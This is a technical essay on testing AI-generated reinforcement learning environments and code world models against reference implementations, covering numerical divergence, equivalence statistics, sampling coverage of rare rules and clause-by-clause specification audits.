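The team translated cart-pole in addition to its five main environments. It trained policies with ten seeds in the new version and in Gymnasium's. Policies reached the maximum return of 500 in both, so the team concluded that the two versions were equivalent for training. This is weak evidence, because policies can reach 500 even when the code has any of the four errors.

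### Why correct programs drift apart

Step-by-step comparison can make correct code look wrong when the system is unstable, because harmless rounding differences can grow large. In cart-pole near upright, if both programs receive the same recorded pushes, the difference between their pole angles grows by about 8 per cent per step, or tenfold every 30 steps. Random pushes topple the pole after a few dozen steps, so a rounding difference of $10^{-8}$ stays far below a tolerance of 0.001. But if a tester records the pushes of a policy that balances for 500 steps and replays them in a program with slightly different rounding, the two angles would differ by roughly 0.05 radians after about 200 steps. The second pole would soon fall, because the pushes were chosen for the first pole's position. An easier way to check for error D is to set the step counter to 499 with the pole upright and take one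 step.

Letting a policy respond to each program separately can make the divergence smaller or larger. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, defined by

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\delta_0$ is a tiny initial difference between two runs and $\delta_t$ the difference at step $t$. When $\lambda$ is negative the runs converge, and when it is positive they separate exponentially. They trained policies with three learning algorithms on simulated control tasks. On a cart-pole balancing task two of the algorithms gave negative exponents, so their policies corrected small differences. On the tasks with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, every algorithm gave positive exponents. A change of 0.0005 degrees in the walker's torso angle led to visibly different motion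 after about 50 steps, and the total reward changed considerably too. With no actions at all, the exponent was zero in every task.

The walker and the cheetah also touch the ground, which abruptly changes the forces on them. If a foot lands one time step earlier in one program, it receives a force that its counterpart doesn't receive until the next step. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) measured gradients, which are how much a small change in an input changes the result, for objects that hit one wall and objects that hit two. The spread of the gradients grew with the length of the run when there were two walls and repeated contacts, but not comparably with one wall. This doesn't prove chaos, because the comparison didn't measure a Lyapunov exponent.

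A program can fail a strict comparison with its own earlier output. GPU programs add numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run, which changes the rounding. *PhysLDM* (2026) simulated dropping a soft tennis racket onto the ground five times, with byte-identical inputs on the same GPU. After the first step, no point differed by more than 0.02 mm between runs. After the impact, the racket came to rest in different poses, and for a typical pair of runs the largest difference at any point was 21 per cent of the racket's size. Deliberately rotating the racket at the start by between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-2}$ radians gave final differences of about the same size, so a large final difference doesn't imply a large cause.

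For most objects, the two runs agreed more closely. When the researchers ran 300 other scenes twice each, the median final difference was 1 mm on objects about a metre across. In 71 scenes, though, the two runs ended more than 1 per cent of the object's size apart, and all of these pairs had agreed to within a millimetre until the object hit the ground. These were deformable objects, which can diverge in many more ways than a robot made of a few rigid parts.

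Before choosing a tolerance, a tester should run the reference against itself, or run it once with seven digits of precision and once with sixteen, to see how quickly the runs diverge. The tester can also copy the reference's recorded state into the new program before every step, so that each comparison covers a single step and earlier differences can't accumulate. Steps on which a contact begins may still need a separate, looser tolerance.

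HalfCheetah, a robot with seven rigid parts and six motors, was the Princeton team's hardest translation. Each action covers five physics steps, and differences from the reference implementation can grow over those steps. The team set a tolerance of 0.001 for positions in a single physics step but allowed accumulated differences of up to 1.0 over five. It attributes the growth to integration error, not to mistakes in the translation. That explanation is incomplete, because two programs that integrate the same equations by the same method make the same integration error. Something else must start the difference, such as rounding or a detail of the contact calculation.

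Large mistakes can pass a comparison with a tolerance of 1.0. In cart-pole, for example, five pushes in the same direction from rest give the correct pole an angular velocity of about 1.48 rad/s and a pole twice as long (error B) about 0.74 rad/s. The difference is below 1.0, so error B would pass. Tests of the individual parts therefore matter much more in HalfCheetah than in the games, where any difference counts as a failure.

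### The five translated environments

The Princeton team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for all the main translations. People wrote the prompts and designed the test structure, and the agent wrote the code. Each environment also went through 100 rollout episodes.

| Environment | Reference | New version | Component tests | Interaction tests | Agreement required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
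| EmuRust | PyBoy, a Game Boy emulator | about 2,200 lines of Rust | 32 | 12 | exact |
| PokeJAX | Pokémon Showdown, over 100,000 lines | 55,629 lines of JAX | 1,890 | 670 | exact |
| HalfCheetah | Gymnasium's MuJoCo version | 1,202 lines of JAX | 48 | 12 | within 0.001 |
| TCGJax | a private Python card game, 29,526 lines | 4,235 lines of JAX | 20 | 24 | exact |
| Pong | an optimised C version | short Rust and JAX versions | 6 | 3 | exact |

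Using the model cost about $0.05 for Pong, $3.26 for HalfCheetah and $4.98 for the card game. The figure for PokeJAX, around $6, is an extrapolation from five of its roughly 30 modules, which took the agent 63 rounds. These figures don't include the time people spent designing the tests.

The agent made four attempts at the contact calculation for HalfCheetah. It first modelled contact with stiff springs, then tried two iterative solvers, and finally copied the method used by MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo. To match a reference within a tight tolerance, the new program has to use the same approximation of contact as the reference, even though a spring model can also be reasonable physics.

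The number of tests relative to the size of the task varies widely. TCGJax has 44 component and interaction tests for more than 1,000 card effects, so few effects can have a dedicated test, and the rest are tested only if their cards come up in 100 games. The tests executed 77 per cent of the lines of code in TCGJax, 96 per cent in HalfCheetah, and 53 per cent in the PokeJAX modules that the team could measure. The team didn't measure how many of the code's branches the tests reached, and it acknowledges that 100 episodes may miss rare events. It chose 100 partly because no new kind of bug appeared in PokeJAX after episode 47.

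The team also reports that it found 68 per cent of PokeJAX's bugs in component tests, 24 per cent in interaction tests and 8 per cent in rollouts. The tests themselves divide in the same proportions. Of the 2,783 tests the team counts for PokeJAX, 1,890 are component tests (68 per cent), 670 are interaction tests (24 per cent) and the remainder make up 8 per cent. It would be a remarkable coincidence for the bugs to divide the same way, and the percentages may describe tests that someone later labelled as bugs. They are therefore poor evidence of how well each level of testing works, including whether most bugs show up early, when they are easiest to locate, and whether rollouts catch bugs that the 2,560 smaller tests miss.

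A separate count of automated tests, made after the translations and including cart-pole, shows that 508 of 518 passed. The team explains five of the ten failures. Four HalfCheetah tests had tolerances too tight for seven-digit arithmetic, and one Pong test depended on the sample size. The other five failures, all in PokeJAX, are unexplained, although the team's summary marks PokeJAX as fully verified.

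### Do component tests speed up repairs?

The team repeated two translations with only rollout tests and compared them with the full procedure:

| Translation | Rounds of repair | Fees | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, rollouts only | 42 | $0.17 | not working after 35 minutes |
| HalfCheetah, all levels | 5 | $0.82 | all 69 tests passed |
| Pong, rollouts only | 15 | $0.047 | working after 8.4 minutes |
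| Pong, all levels | 13 | $0.050 | working after 3.5 minutes |

In HalfCheetah, the agent with only rollouts made errors such as a wrong sign in the Coriolis forces, which arise when connected parts rotate. It could see that the motion became unstable but couldn't tell which function was responsible, so it kept rewriting the code and adding patches. A test of one function would have pointed to the cause. For example, a test that the velocity-dependent forces stay within a bound checks only the code that computes them. In Pong, a wrong bounce is easy to trace without such tests, which would explain the small difference there.

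The reasoning is convincing, but the experiment is too small to measure the benefit. The team describes one run per row and calls the two comparisons two data points. An agent can get stuck on one attempt and succeed on the next, so the HalfCheetah result could be partly luck. The team also suggests that rollouts alone stop being enough somewhere between simple games and robots with at least six joints. Two tasks can't establish such a threshold, especially since they differ in much more than the number of joints.

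The rounds also differed in cost. A round cost about $0.004 in the failed HalfCheetah run and about $0.16 in the successful one, 40 times as much. At $0.004 per round, the agent in the failed run could have had around 200 rounds for $0.82. We don't know whether it would have succeeded, but comparing only the number of rounds makes the full procedure look far more economical than it was.

The successful run's figures also seem to cover only part of a longer process. Elsewhere the team reports that translating HalfCheetah with the same model took 20 rounds and cost $3.26 across the four versions of the contact solver. A quarter of each is 5 rounds and $0.82, which are the figures in the comparison. They may therefore describe one version of the solver or an average over the four, and in either case it would be fairer to compare 42 unsuccessful rounds with 20 successful ones.

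The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of tests. When the team gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the same prompts and tests, it passed all 69 HalfCheetah tests in 6 rounds, compared with 20 rounds for Gemini.

### Testing for equivalence

A policy's score varies from run to run, so even identical programs rarely give identical averages. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they don't, the programs might be equal, or the sample might be too small to tell. In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest acceptable difference, and the programs count as equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger.

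The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) does this with two calculations. Let $d$ be the observed difference between the averages and $SE$ its standard error, the uncertainty due to the limited number of runs. The test requires

$$\frac{d + \Delta}{SE} > c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d - \Delta}{SE} < -c,$$

where $c$ is about 1.7 for samples of this size at the 5 per cent level. The first condition rules out a difference below $-\Delta$, and the second rules out one above $\Delta$. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

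The table gives the Princeton team's transfer scores for four of the environments, in points for Pong and HalfCheetah and as shares of games won for the other two.

| Environment and training program | Score in that program | Score in the other | Difference | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, C | 28.01 ± 0.28 | 28.04 ± 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah, MJX | 1389 ± 511 | 1398 ± 497 | 9 | 100 |
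| HalfCheetah, new code | 1026 ± 636 | 1133 ± 562 | 107 | 100 |
| TCGJax, new code | 0.583 ± 0.062 | 0.558 ± 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| TCGJax, Python | 0.575 ± 0.054 | 0.543 ± 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| PokeJAX, new code | 0.406 ± 0.003 | 0.406 ± 0.003 | 0 | 0.02 |
| PokeJAX, Showdown | 0.313 ± 0.007 | 0.313 ± 0.007 | 0 | 0.02 |

Pong passes easily if the figures after ± are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the number of seeds in the team's verification table. The standard error is then about 0.13, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.19 to 0.25, well inside the margin of 1.0. The Game Boy scores are not in the table, but they differ by at most 0.02 with a margin of 0.5, so they should pass too.

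The team says that every environment passed at the 5 per cent level, but this can't be true of the HalfCheetah policies trained in the new code. Their average score differs by 107 between the two programs ($d$) and the margin ($\Delta$) is 100, so $(d-\Delta)/SE$ is positive, whereas passing requires a value below −1.7. The test would fail however many runs produced these averages. The team describes the result as a policy retaining 110 per cent of its score, but an unexplained gain is as much a sign that the programs differ as a loss would be.

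The policies trained in MJX differ by only 9 points, but their scores vary so much that ten runs would give a confidence interval for the difference of about −380 to 400. Bringing that interval within the margin would take about 170 independent runs in each program. The card game's two rows would need fewer runs, about 26 and 43, but still more than ten.

These estimates treat the scores in the two programs as independent. If the tester runs each policy from the same starts in both programs and analyses the difference for each pair, much of the variation cancels and fewer runs may be enough. If the games are exactly equivalent and the random numbers are matched, every pair should give a difference of zero, as in PokeJAX. TCGJax is also supposed to match its reference exactly, so its differences of 0.025 and 0.032 suggest that the team didn't use the same random numbers in both programs. Using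 the same random numbers would be a much stricter test than comparing averages.

The method's formal algorithm uses a weaker stopping rule than TOST. The agent keeps making repairs until the gap between the scores is "not statistically significant". With ten runs, the gap of 107 has a standard error of about 270, so it is far from significant and the algorithm would accept it. Fewer runs make it easier to declare the programs equivalent under this rule, but harder under TOST.

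For HalfCheetah, the agent translated Gymnasium's version, but the transfer test uses MJX as the reference. The team compares the translation with the Gymnasium original using training curves, which reach similar rewards, but acknowledges that overlapping curves aren't enough to prove equivalence.

### The two PokeJAX win rates

Each policy wins exactly as often in PokeJAX as in Showdown, which is the best possible transfer result. But the policies trained in PokeJAX won 40.6 per cent of their games, and those trained in Showdown won 31.3 per cent.

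The team's algorithm trains a policy in the new program, scores it in the reference and computes a "reward gap". Whether there is a gap depends on which scores one compares. A single policy's score does not change between the two programs, so by that measure the gap is zero. But when a policy trained in the new program and one trained in the reference are both scored on Showdown, their scores differ by 0.093, more than four times the margin of 0.02. The second comparison is more useful to researchers, because a fast translation is meant to replace the slow program during training.

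The most likely explanation is unequal training, as the Showdown policies may have had less practice. PokeJAX ran at about 145,000 steps per second during training and Showdown at 681. The team estimates that a training schedule that takes under 15 minutes in PokeJAX would take more than four days on Showdown. The team could test this explanation by training policies in both programs for the same number of steps with the same seeds and comparing their win rates.

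However, an error in the code around the game could produce the same pattern. Error D, for example, gives the learning algorithm wrong targets but doesn't change any policy's score. A transfer test holds the policy fixed and compares scores, so it can't detect a mistake that affects only learning. Comparing every output that the learning algorithm uses, including both end-of-episode flags, would also check for such mistakes.

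### When the reference is wrong

All four levels measure agreement with the reference, so they can't detect an error that both programs share. The risk of a shared error is high in a translation, because the prompt contains the reference's source code and the agent's task is to reproduce its behaviour. If the reference cart-pole had a pole twice the correct length, a faithful translation would too. The recorded answers in the component tests would contain the same error, every rollout would match, and policies would transfer perfectly, whereas an agent that corrected the length would fail.

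Pokémon Showdown is a reference implementation with known errors. The group pkmn aims to reproduce both the original games and Showdown, and its engine has a separate mode for each because the two sometimes behave differently. In Showdown mode, the engine deliberately copies bugs in individual effects, such as those of a particular move, but not bugs that stem from a misunderstanding of the game's basic mechanics or from design choices in Showdown's code that the engine would have to repeat. pkmn compares its engine with a patched version of Showdown that removes some of the worst problems. Most battles then come out the same in both programs, and pkmn documents the circumstances in which they don't.

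The right reference depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a policy to win on Showdown needs an environment that reproduces Showdown's bugs, since they affect the games the policy will play. For studying the original game, those bugs need to be removed. Agreement between PokeJAX and Showdown supports the first use but doesn't establish how well either program represents the original game.

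A generated HalfCheetah environment that matches MuJoCo also reproduces MuJoCo's contact model, so the match is no evidence of how a real robot's foot behaves on a real floor. Some contact models assume that bodies are perfectly rigid, while others allow a little compression and push the bodies apart like a spring. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* treats three robot simulators as identical when bodies move without touching, and tests only their contact models.

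TCGJax had no existing reference implementation, so the Princeton team wrote one in Python, using the rules of Pokémon TCG Pocket, a mobile card game, that they collected from official websites. This adds another step at which errors can enter. The agent then translated the Python program into JAX. The team kept the Python version private so that it couldn't be in the agent's training data, which makes TCGJax a fair test of whether the method works on unfamiliar code. However, the rules of the game and of related games were public.

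The comparison covers only the translation from Python to JAX. Suppose the Python program gives a card's attack 30 points of damage, but the official text says 50. The JAX version would copy the 30, all 100 games would match exactly, and a policy trained in either program would learn to undervalue the card. With more than 1,000 card effects to convert from web pages into code, some mistakes of this kind are likely.

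In an early attempt, the agent made a large mistake by using rules from a different trading card game, possibly because it was more familiar with that game. Component tests and a check against the written rules caught the mistake, and the agent corrected the code in further rounds. If the Python program had also used the wrong rules, its recorded answers would have matched the faulty code, and only the check against the written rules could have exposed the mistake.

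## Does agreement on sampled steps carry over to trained policies?

A comparison with a reference implementation covers only the states that the test episodes reach. Testers usually pick actions at random or from a script, whereas a trained policy moves toward states that earned reward in training, so it can visit very different parts of the environment than the test episodes did.

Suppose the cart-pole sketch had `x > 2.4` in place of `abs(x) > 2.4`, so that running off the left end of the track didn't end the episode. Random pushes topple the pole after a few dozen steps, when the cart has usually moved less than half a metre, so random rollouts would almost never expose the mistake. A trained policy balances the pole for 500 steps, or ten seconds. If it lets the cart drift left at 0.5 m/s, it scores 500 in the faulty program and about 240 in the correct one. Training won't remove the drift,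 because the faulty program never ends an episode for drifting left.

### What a clean sample rules out

Let $p$ be the share of episodes that contain at least one mismatch. The chance that $N$ independent episodes contain none is $(1-p)^N$. For 100 episodes this chance drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 3 per cent. A tester who finds no mismatch in 100 episodes can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent of episodes contain one. In general, with confidence $1-\delta$,

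$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

which is roughly $3/N$ at the 95 per cent level.

A rule that fires once in 10,000 steps has a probability of $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$ of not appearing in 10,000 independent samples, and it takes about 30,000 samples to bring that below 5 per cent. The rule is much more likely to appear during training. At PokeJAX's training speed of 145,000 steps per second, it would fire about 14 times a second.

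Steps from one episode aren't independent, which makes a rare rule easier to miss. Suppose the rule fires for 50 steps in a row, but only in one episode out of 1,000, and each episode has 500 steps. The rule still fires once in 10,000 steps on average. But a sample of 10,000 steps covers only 20 episodes, and there is a 98 per cent chance that the rule fires in none of them.

The bound also assumes that nobody changes the program after seeing the sample, as Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, points out. An agent that edits its code until 100 recorded episodes match may end up with code that matches little else. One can allow for this by counting every program the agent might have written, which gives the bound

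$$p \le \frac{(\ell+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

for programs of at most $\ell$ bits. For a program of one kilobyte (8,000 bits), this falls below 100 per cent only after about 5,500 episodes. It is far cheaper to run 100 fresh episodes after the last repair.

The bound holds only for the policy that chose the sampled actions. With two actions to choose from, a random policy follows any particular sequence of 16 actions about once in 65,536 episodes, while a trained policy might follow it every time.

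### Code world models

Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from board and card games, where researchers have language models write code world models. A code world model is a program that predicts an environment's next state from the current state and an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach from one in which the language model itself predicts each next state.

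Such a program contains much the same functions as a reinforcement learning environment. The usual difference is that an agent consults it during play through Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations in the program and concentrates on the promising ones. Like a trained policy, the search favors states that score well, including any that score well only because the program is wrong.

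In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the idea on ten games, four of them new. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program for each game from a text description of the rules and five recorded games of random play. A script turned every recorded step into unit tests that compared the program's next state, observation, reward and legal moves with the record. Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or the limit on calls was reached.

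Lehrach and colleagues tested whether the programs had merely fitted the five recorded games by checking them on 10,000 further steps from 100 games. Each player in these games was either random or a tree search that used the true rules, so the sample included some competent play. They also ran matches between two agents that used the same kind of search, one in the generated program and the other in the true game. The table gives the results for the seven games with a winner and a loser, as percentages averaged over playing first and second. The programs for all seven had passed every test from the five recorded games.

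| Game | Held-out tests passed | Games won | Games lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Generalised chess | 100 | 33.5 | 30 |
| Quadranto | 100 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Backgammon | 99.93 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| Hand of war | 98.14 | 25.5 | 66.5 |

The agent was competitive in games where the program passed every held-out test. In backgammon, the program failed about 7 tests in 10,000, and the agent lost more than nine games in ten. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won in any of the games without hidden information, which include backgammon, so either that sentence or the backgammon row in their table must be wrong. If the row is right, the losses could still have a cause other than the program's errors, such as the way the search handles dice. They also report that the program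 was perfectly accurate during backgammon games against Gemini, but Gemini forfeited all of those games, which may have ended before any difficult positions arose.

In Hand of war, a card game, the agent lost more often than it won even against a player who moved at random. The function that guesses the hidden cards passed only 94 per cent of its held-out tests. With a version that passed all of them, the agent beat the random player about 61 to 26, although the rules themselves were slightly less accurate. Bargaining doesn't fit the pattern, because the agent earned more than its rival even though its program passed 98.3 per cent of held-out tests, not all of them. That agent also had a generated function for estimating how good a position was, which its rival lacked.

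In an appendix, Lehrach and colleagues report the experiment closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained policies with PPO for 10 million steps entirely inside the generated programs, then had them play the true games. The policies beat a random player in every game tested, so they had learned something useful from the programs. The experiment left out gin rummy, whose program failed about a quarter of its tests. The other opponents were Gemini and search agents, so the results don't show how much better the same training would have worked in the true games.

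### A rule that random play seldom reaches

Aguilar Martín tried to build a case where random sampling fails and found it harder than expected. On several small games with complete rules, any generated program that matched the sampled games was also right, or almost entirely right, in the states that a tree search visited. A check of all 5,478 reachable states in tic-tac-toe found no error that could affect play. In Connect Four, invented rules that strongly affected good play also came up in 12 to 38 per cent of random games.

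The case that worked uses a chess game on a five-by-five board, taken from Lehrach and colleagues, with one added rule. If the game reaches 100 moves with both generals still on the board, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would be a draw. Random games seldom last that long, and the rule decided 76 of 3,000 of them, or 2.5 per cent. Skilled players avoid early blunders, so their games last longer. Aguilar Martín says the rule decides about half of skilled games. That looks too high, because between 28 and 43 per cent of such games reached the limit in the paper's own measurements.

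GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the added rule, each tested on its own sample of 40 random games. The rule comes up in 2.5 per cent of random games, so a sample misses it with probability $0.975^{40} \approx 0.36$. Nine programs matched all 40 of their games, and none of those nine samples included the rule. The ten programs whose samples did include it never reached 100 per cent agreement, and the remaining program failed for an unrelated reason.

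The nine passing programs then guided a tree search against an opponent that searched with the true rules. Scores are in per cent, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Program that guides the search | Score |
| --- | --- |
| True rules | 49.5 |
| Hand-written, lacks only the added rule | 40.4 |
| Generated from incomplete rules, passed its test | 34.5 |
| Generated from complete rules | 47.1 |

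Omitting the rule alone lowers performance by about 9 points, with an uncertainty range of 6.5 to 11.7. The generated programs did worse still, perhaps because they had other faults. A search that scores move 100 as a draw does not penalize being a piece down as the limit approaches, while its opponent plays to be a piece ahead. Yet the programs without the rule agreed with the true game in at least 98 per cent of the states the search visited, because the states that decide the game are too few to change the average much.

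Aguilar Martín summarises the risk as

$$\text{expected loss} = \kappa\,(1-r)^N,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost in play of lacking the rule, $r$ the share of random games that reveal it, and $N$ the number of test games. With $\kappa$ at 9.1 points and 40 games, the expected loss is 3.3 points. With 100 games, the number of episodes in the Princeton team's comparisons, the chance of missing this rule would be 8 per cent, and with 117 games 5 per cent. So a rule like this one is within reach of ordinary testing, and much rarer rules are not.

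The experiment is weak evidence of how often models make mistakes, because the description omitted the rule and the programs followed the description. When given the complete rules, the model wrote a program that passed in all 20 attempts.

### Twenty-four exact rollouts from three programs

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs for three small simulated worlds: a software project, a shared orchard and a hospital queue. They ran each program through eight scripts of 20 actions and compared it with a hand-written version. All 24 rollouts matched exactly (reported 95 per cent interval for the match rate: 0.86 to 1.00). When the language model predicted each next state itself, none of the 24 rollouts matched exactly.

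The interval is limited evidence of whether the model writes correct programs. The worlds are deterministic and the model wrote one program for each, so if a program is correct, all eight of its rollouts succeed. Counting programs instead of rollouts gives three successes out of three, for which the same formula gives an interval of 0.44 to 1.00.

The set-up also favours success in ways the chess experiment did not. The model received all the rules, the fixed script does not search for states where the program might be wrong, and the worlds have few rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues raised the number of interacting rules, the same model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent with four rules to 53 per cent with eight and 15 per cent with sixteen. Current models can surely manage more than four rules, but the experiment does not show their limit.

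Another of their experiments shows that exact rollouts are weak evidence that a program is correct. They built a "memoriser", which stores 10,000 observed steps and answers each query with the most similar stored step. It completed all eight rollouts exactly, but got only 30 per cent right on test states chosen to exercise every branch of the rules. The generated program got all of those test states right, which is better evidence for it than the 24 rollouts.

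Schwoebel and colleagues call a program verified if it runs and keeps certain declared conditions true, such as a count never going negative. This check accepted every program written by a weaker 3-billion-parameter model, though none of them had every branch right.

### From games to robots

The coverage arithmetic applies to any program once the tester has defined a mismatch. In a physics simulation, that definition includes a tolerance, and differences smaller than the tolerance can still add up in a policy's favour. Suppose a contact error adds 0.0009 m/s to a robot's speed at every step. The error is within a tolerance of 0.001 m/s, but over 1,000 steps it could add 0.9 m/s if nothing opposed it, and a policy rewarded for speed would learn to use it.

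Random sampling works well for errors that affect every episode, such as reversed gravity (error A) or a pole of the wrong length (error B). Some parts of a robot simulation resemble the 100-move rule because they apply only in particular states, such as when a joint reaches its stop, a foot lands hard, two limbs collide or an episode ends. A cheetah robot that moves its motors at random mostly twitches near its starting pose, while a trained one runs and puts its joints and feet into states that no random test has covered. Where the motion is smooth, a test in one state gives some evidence about nearby states, but not about states on the other side of a sudden contact.

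These studies don't test how large the effect is in continuous control. Aguilar Martín only suggests continuous settings for future work. Schwoebel and colleagues mention a cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down. Their program matched the real environment exactly, and a planner using it succeeded in every episode, but they give only a summary. A planner also receives the true state after every action and can correct course, whereas a policy trained entirely in a faulty program gets no feedback from the real environment until it is deployed.

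### Tests aimed at each rule

The easiest remedy is to put the program directly into the rare states. A tester goes through the specification and writes a test on each side of every threshold. The step-counter test for error D (the time limit reported as termination) already does this. The tester would also place the pole at 11.9 and 12.1 degrees on both sides of vertical, and the cart at 2.39 and 2.41 m on both sides of the center, which catches the missing `abs`.

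Some states are hard to specify by hand, so the tester has to choose actions that lead to them. Schwoebel and colleagues simulated this with 108 possible versions of the rules for their software project. New bugs appear in proportion to accumulated "debt", but the exact proportion can be seen only when debt is high. A program that chose each action to rule out as many versions as possible, and built up debt when the best choice was unclear, found the right version in about 11 steps for all five hidden rules they tried. Random actions never identified two of the five within the budget, because they rarely let enough debt accumulate.

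Tests like these cover only the rules the tester knows about. They would have missed the 100-move rule if the tester had worked from the same incomplete description as the model. They also check rules one at a time, and a card game with 1,000 effects has about half a million pairs that might interact.

### States from trained policies

A trained policy can also supply the states for a single-step comparison. The tester runs the policy in the reference and copies each state it visits into the new program. This comparison shows where the two programs differ, which a policy transfer test does not.

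Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how much a few states that random play rarely reaches can matter. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the only safe move in each of eight rounds. Any other move loses at once. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which they can infer from the moves they saw. Two random players both survive once in 65,536 games. The program under test contained a deliberate error that reversed the inferred type, but only in the final round. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 checks found no mismatch, yet an agent that used the program lost all 1,200 of its games against an agent that used the correct version. Replacing one of the random games with a competent player's game revealed four mismatches.

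In cart-pole, likewise, a single episode by a policy that can balance is enough to expose error D, provided the tester compares both flags.

If a share $\lambda$ of the $N$ test episodes comes from a trained policy and no episode contains a mismatch, that policy's mismatch rate is limited to about $3/(\lambda N)$. With 200 episodes, half random and half from the trained policy, the limit is 3 per cent for each. This also limits the error in the policy's average score. If the two programs agree exactly until the first mismatch, only episodes that contain a mismatch can end with different scores. In cart-pole, where scores run from 0 to 500, a 3 per cent mismatch rate can change the average by at most 15 points.

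It matters where the policy was trained. In Beacon the competent player used the correct rules, so the faulty program had no influence on which states the test covered. With the missing `abs`, though, a policy trained in the correct program learns to stay on the track and may never reach the left end. A policy trained in the faulty program has no reason to avoid it. Testers should therefore use policies from both. (Agents that deliberately search for faults in a simulation come up in a later section.)

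If no reference exists, the tester can still use the recorded states to run property tests, such as the power balance, or to compare several independently generated programs. Schwoebel and colleagues tried the comparison with 30 programs for their small worlds, and the majority was right every time. The majority would be wrong if most of the programs misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

### Repeating the tests as policies improve

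A policy halfway through training visits different states from the finished one, so a clean test early in training doesn't cover later policies. A tester could save the policy at ten points during training and run 100 fresh episodes with each. For 95 per cent confidence in all ten results together, the limit per policy rises from 3.0 to $\ln(10/0.05)/100 \approx 5.3$ per cent, and running about 177 episodes per policy would bring it back to 3 per cent. Even with a slow reference, the tests are quick. At 681 steps per second, the speed of Pokémon Showdown in the Princeton team's tests, 100 episodes of 500 steps take less than a minute and a half.

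Aguilar Martín tried repeated testing on the chess game. In each of three rounds, the current faulty program guided the play, and the true game supplied the correct result for every state visited. The number of examples in which the 100-move rule applied grew from none to 3, then 5, then 11, so the testing detected the error.

However, the model couldn't work out the missing rule from the examples, even with 54 real ones. The error messages had been cutting off the expected values, but after this was corrected, all 12 new attempts still lacked the rule, though the model fixed everything else in 9 of them. In a small side test, Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatches and concluded that its program already matched the specification, which was right in a sense, because the specification didn't mention the 100-move limit. Adding one sentence about the limit was enough for GPT-5.4-mini to write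 the rule correctly at the first attempt. Newer models may be better at inferring a rule from examples, but when a test shows a persistent mismatch, an engineer should check whether the specification mentions the behaviour before asking the agent for another repair.

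## How can code be audited against a written specification?

A test can expose a mistake in a rule only if the test episode triggers that rule. But someone who reads a program alongside its specification can check a rule that applies once in 10,000 steps as easily as one that applies on every step. Reading also requires no reference implementation, though it does require a specification. Under FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, a guide from the US regulator of medical devices, a manufacturer can't complete validation without an established requirements specification.

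### The cart-pole, clause by clause

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the specification into numbered clauses that each make one claim.
2. Find the code that implements each clause, and follow its values to the places where the program uses them.
3. Mark the clause as met, missing or contradicted.
4. Go through the code in the other direction and list everything that no clause asks for.

Splitting the specification takes care because one line can contain several requirements. "Truncation: after 500 steps" requires that the episode end at step 500 and that the `truncated` flag report it. Error D (reporting the time limit as termination) meets the first requirement but violates the second, so an auditor who treats the line as a single clause might find the number 500 in the code and mark the line as satisfied. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores coding agents against checklists,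 had people review the checklists. They judged over 95 per cent of the items sound, and the faults they found included items that merged several requirements or allowed more than one reading.

Suppose that the cart-pole sketch contains all four errors. An auditor would mark most clauses as met, including the masses, the forces, the reward and the integration method. These are the clauses that need a closer look:

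| Clause | Code | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity is 9.8 m/s² | `G = 9.8`, used as `-G * sin(th)` | number correct, sign wrong (error A) |
| The pole's half-length is 0.5 m | `HALF = 1.0` | contradicted (error B) |
| All four numbers start between −0.05 and 0.05 | none, as the sketch has no `reset` function | missing |
| The episode terminates beyond 12 degrees | `abs(th) > 12` | contradicted (error C) |
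| The episode ends after 500 steps | `self.t >= 500` | met |
| The `truncated` flag reports that ending | the same line sets `terminated` | contradicted (error D) |

Reading alone is enough to find errors B, C and D. The variable's name makes error B obvious. If the line were `LENGTH = 1.0`, the value would be right for a one-metre pole, and the auditor would see the mistake only where the formula uses it as a half-length. In error C, the number in the code matches the specification, so the auditor has to notice that the program passes the same angle to `sin`, which takes radians.

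Error A is the hardest to find by reading, because the specification gives only the size of gravity, and the code gets that right. To see that the minus sign is wrong, an auditor has to work out that gravity pushes a leaning pole further over when the angle is measured from upright. One remedy is to add a clause to the specification describing how the pole should behave, such as "a tilted pole that nothing pushes accelerates away from upright". A tester can also use the clause as the assertion in a property test.

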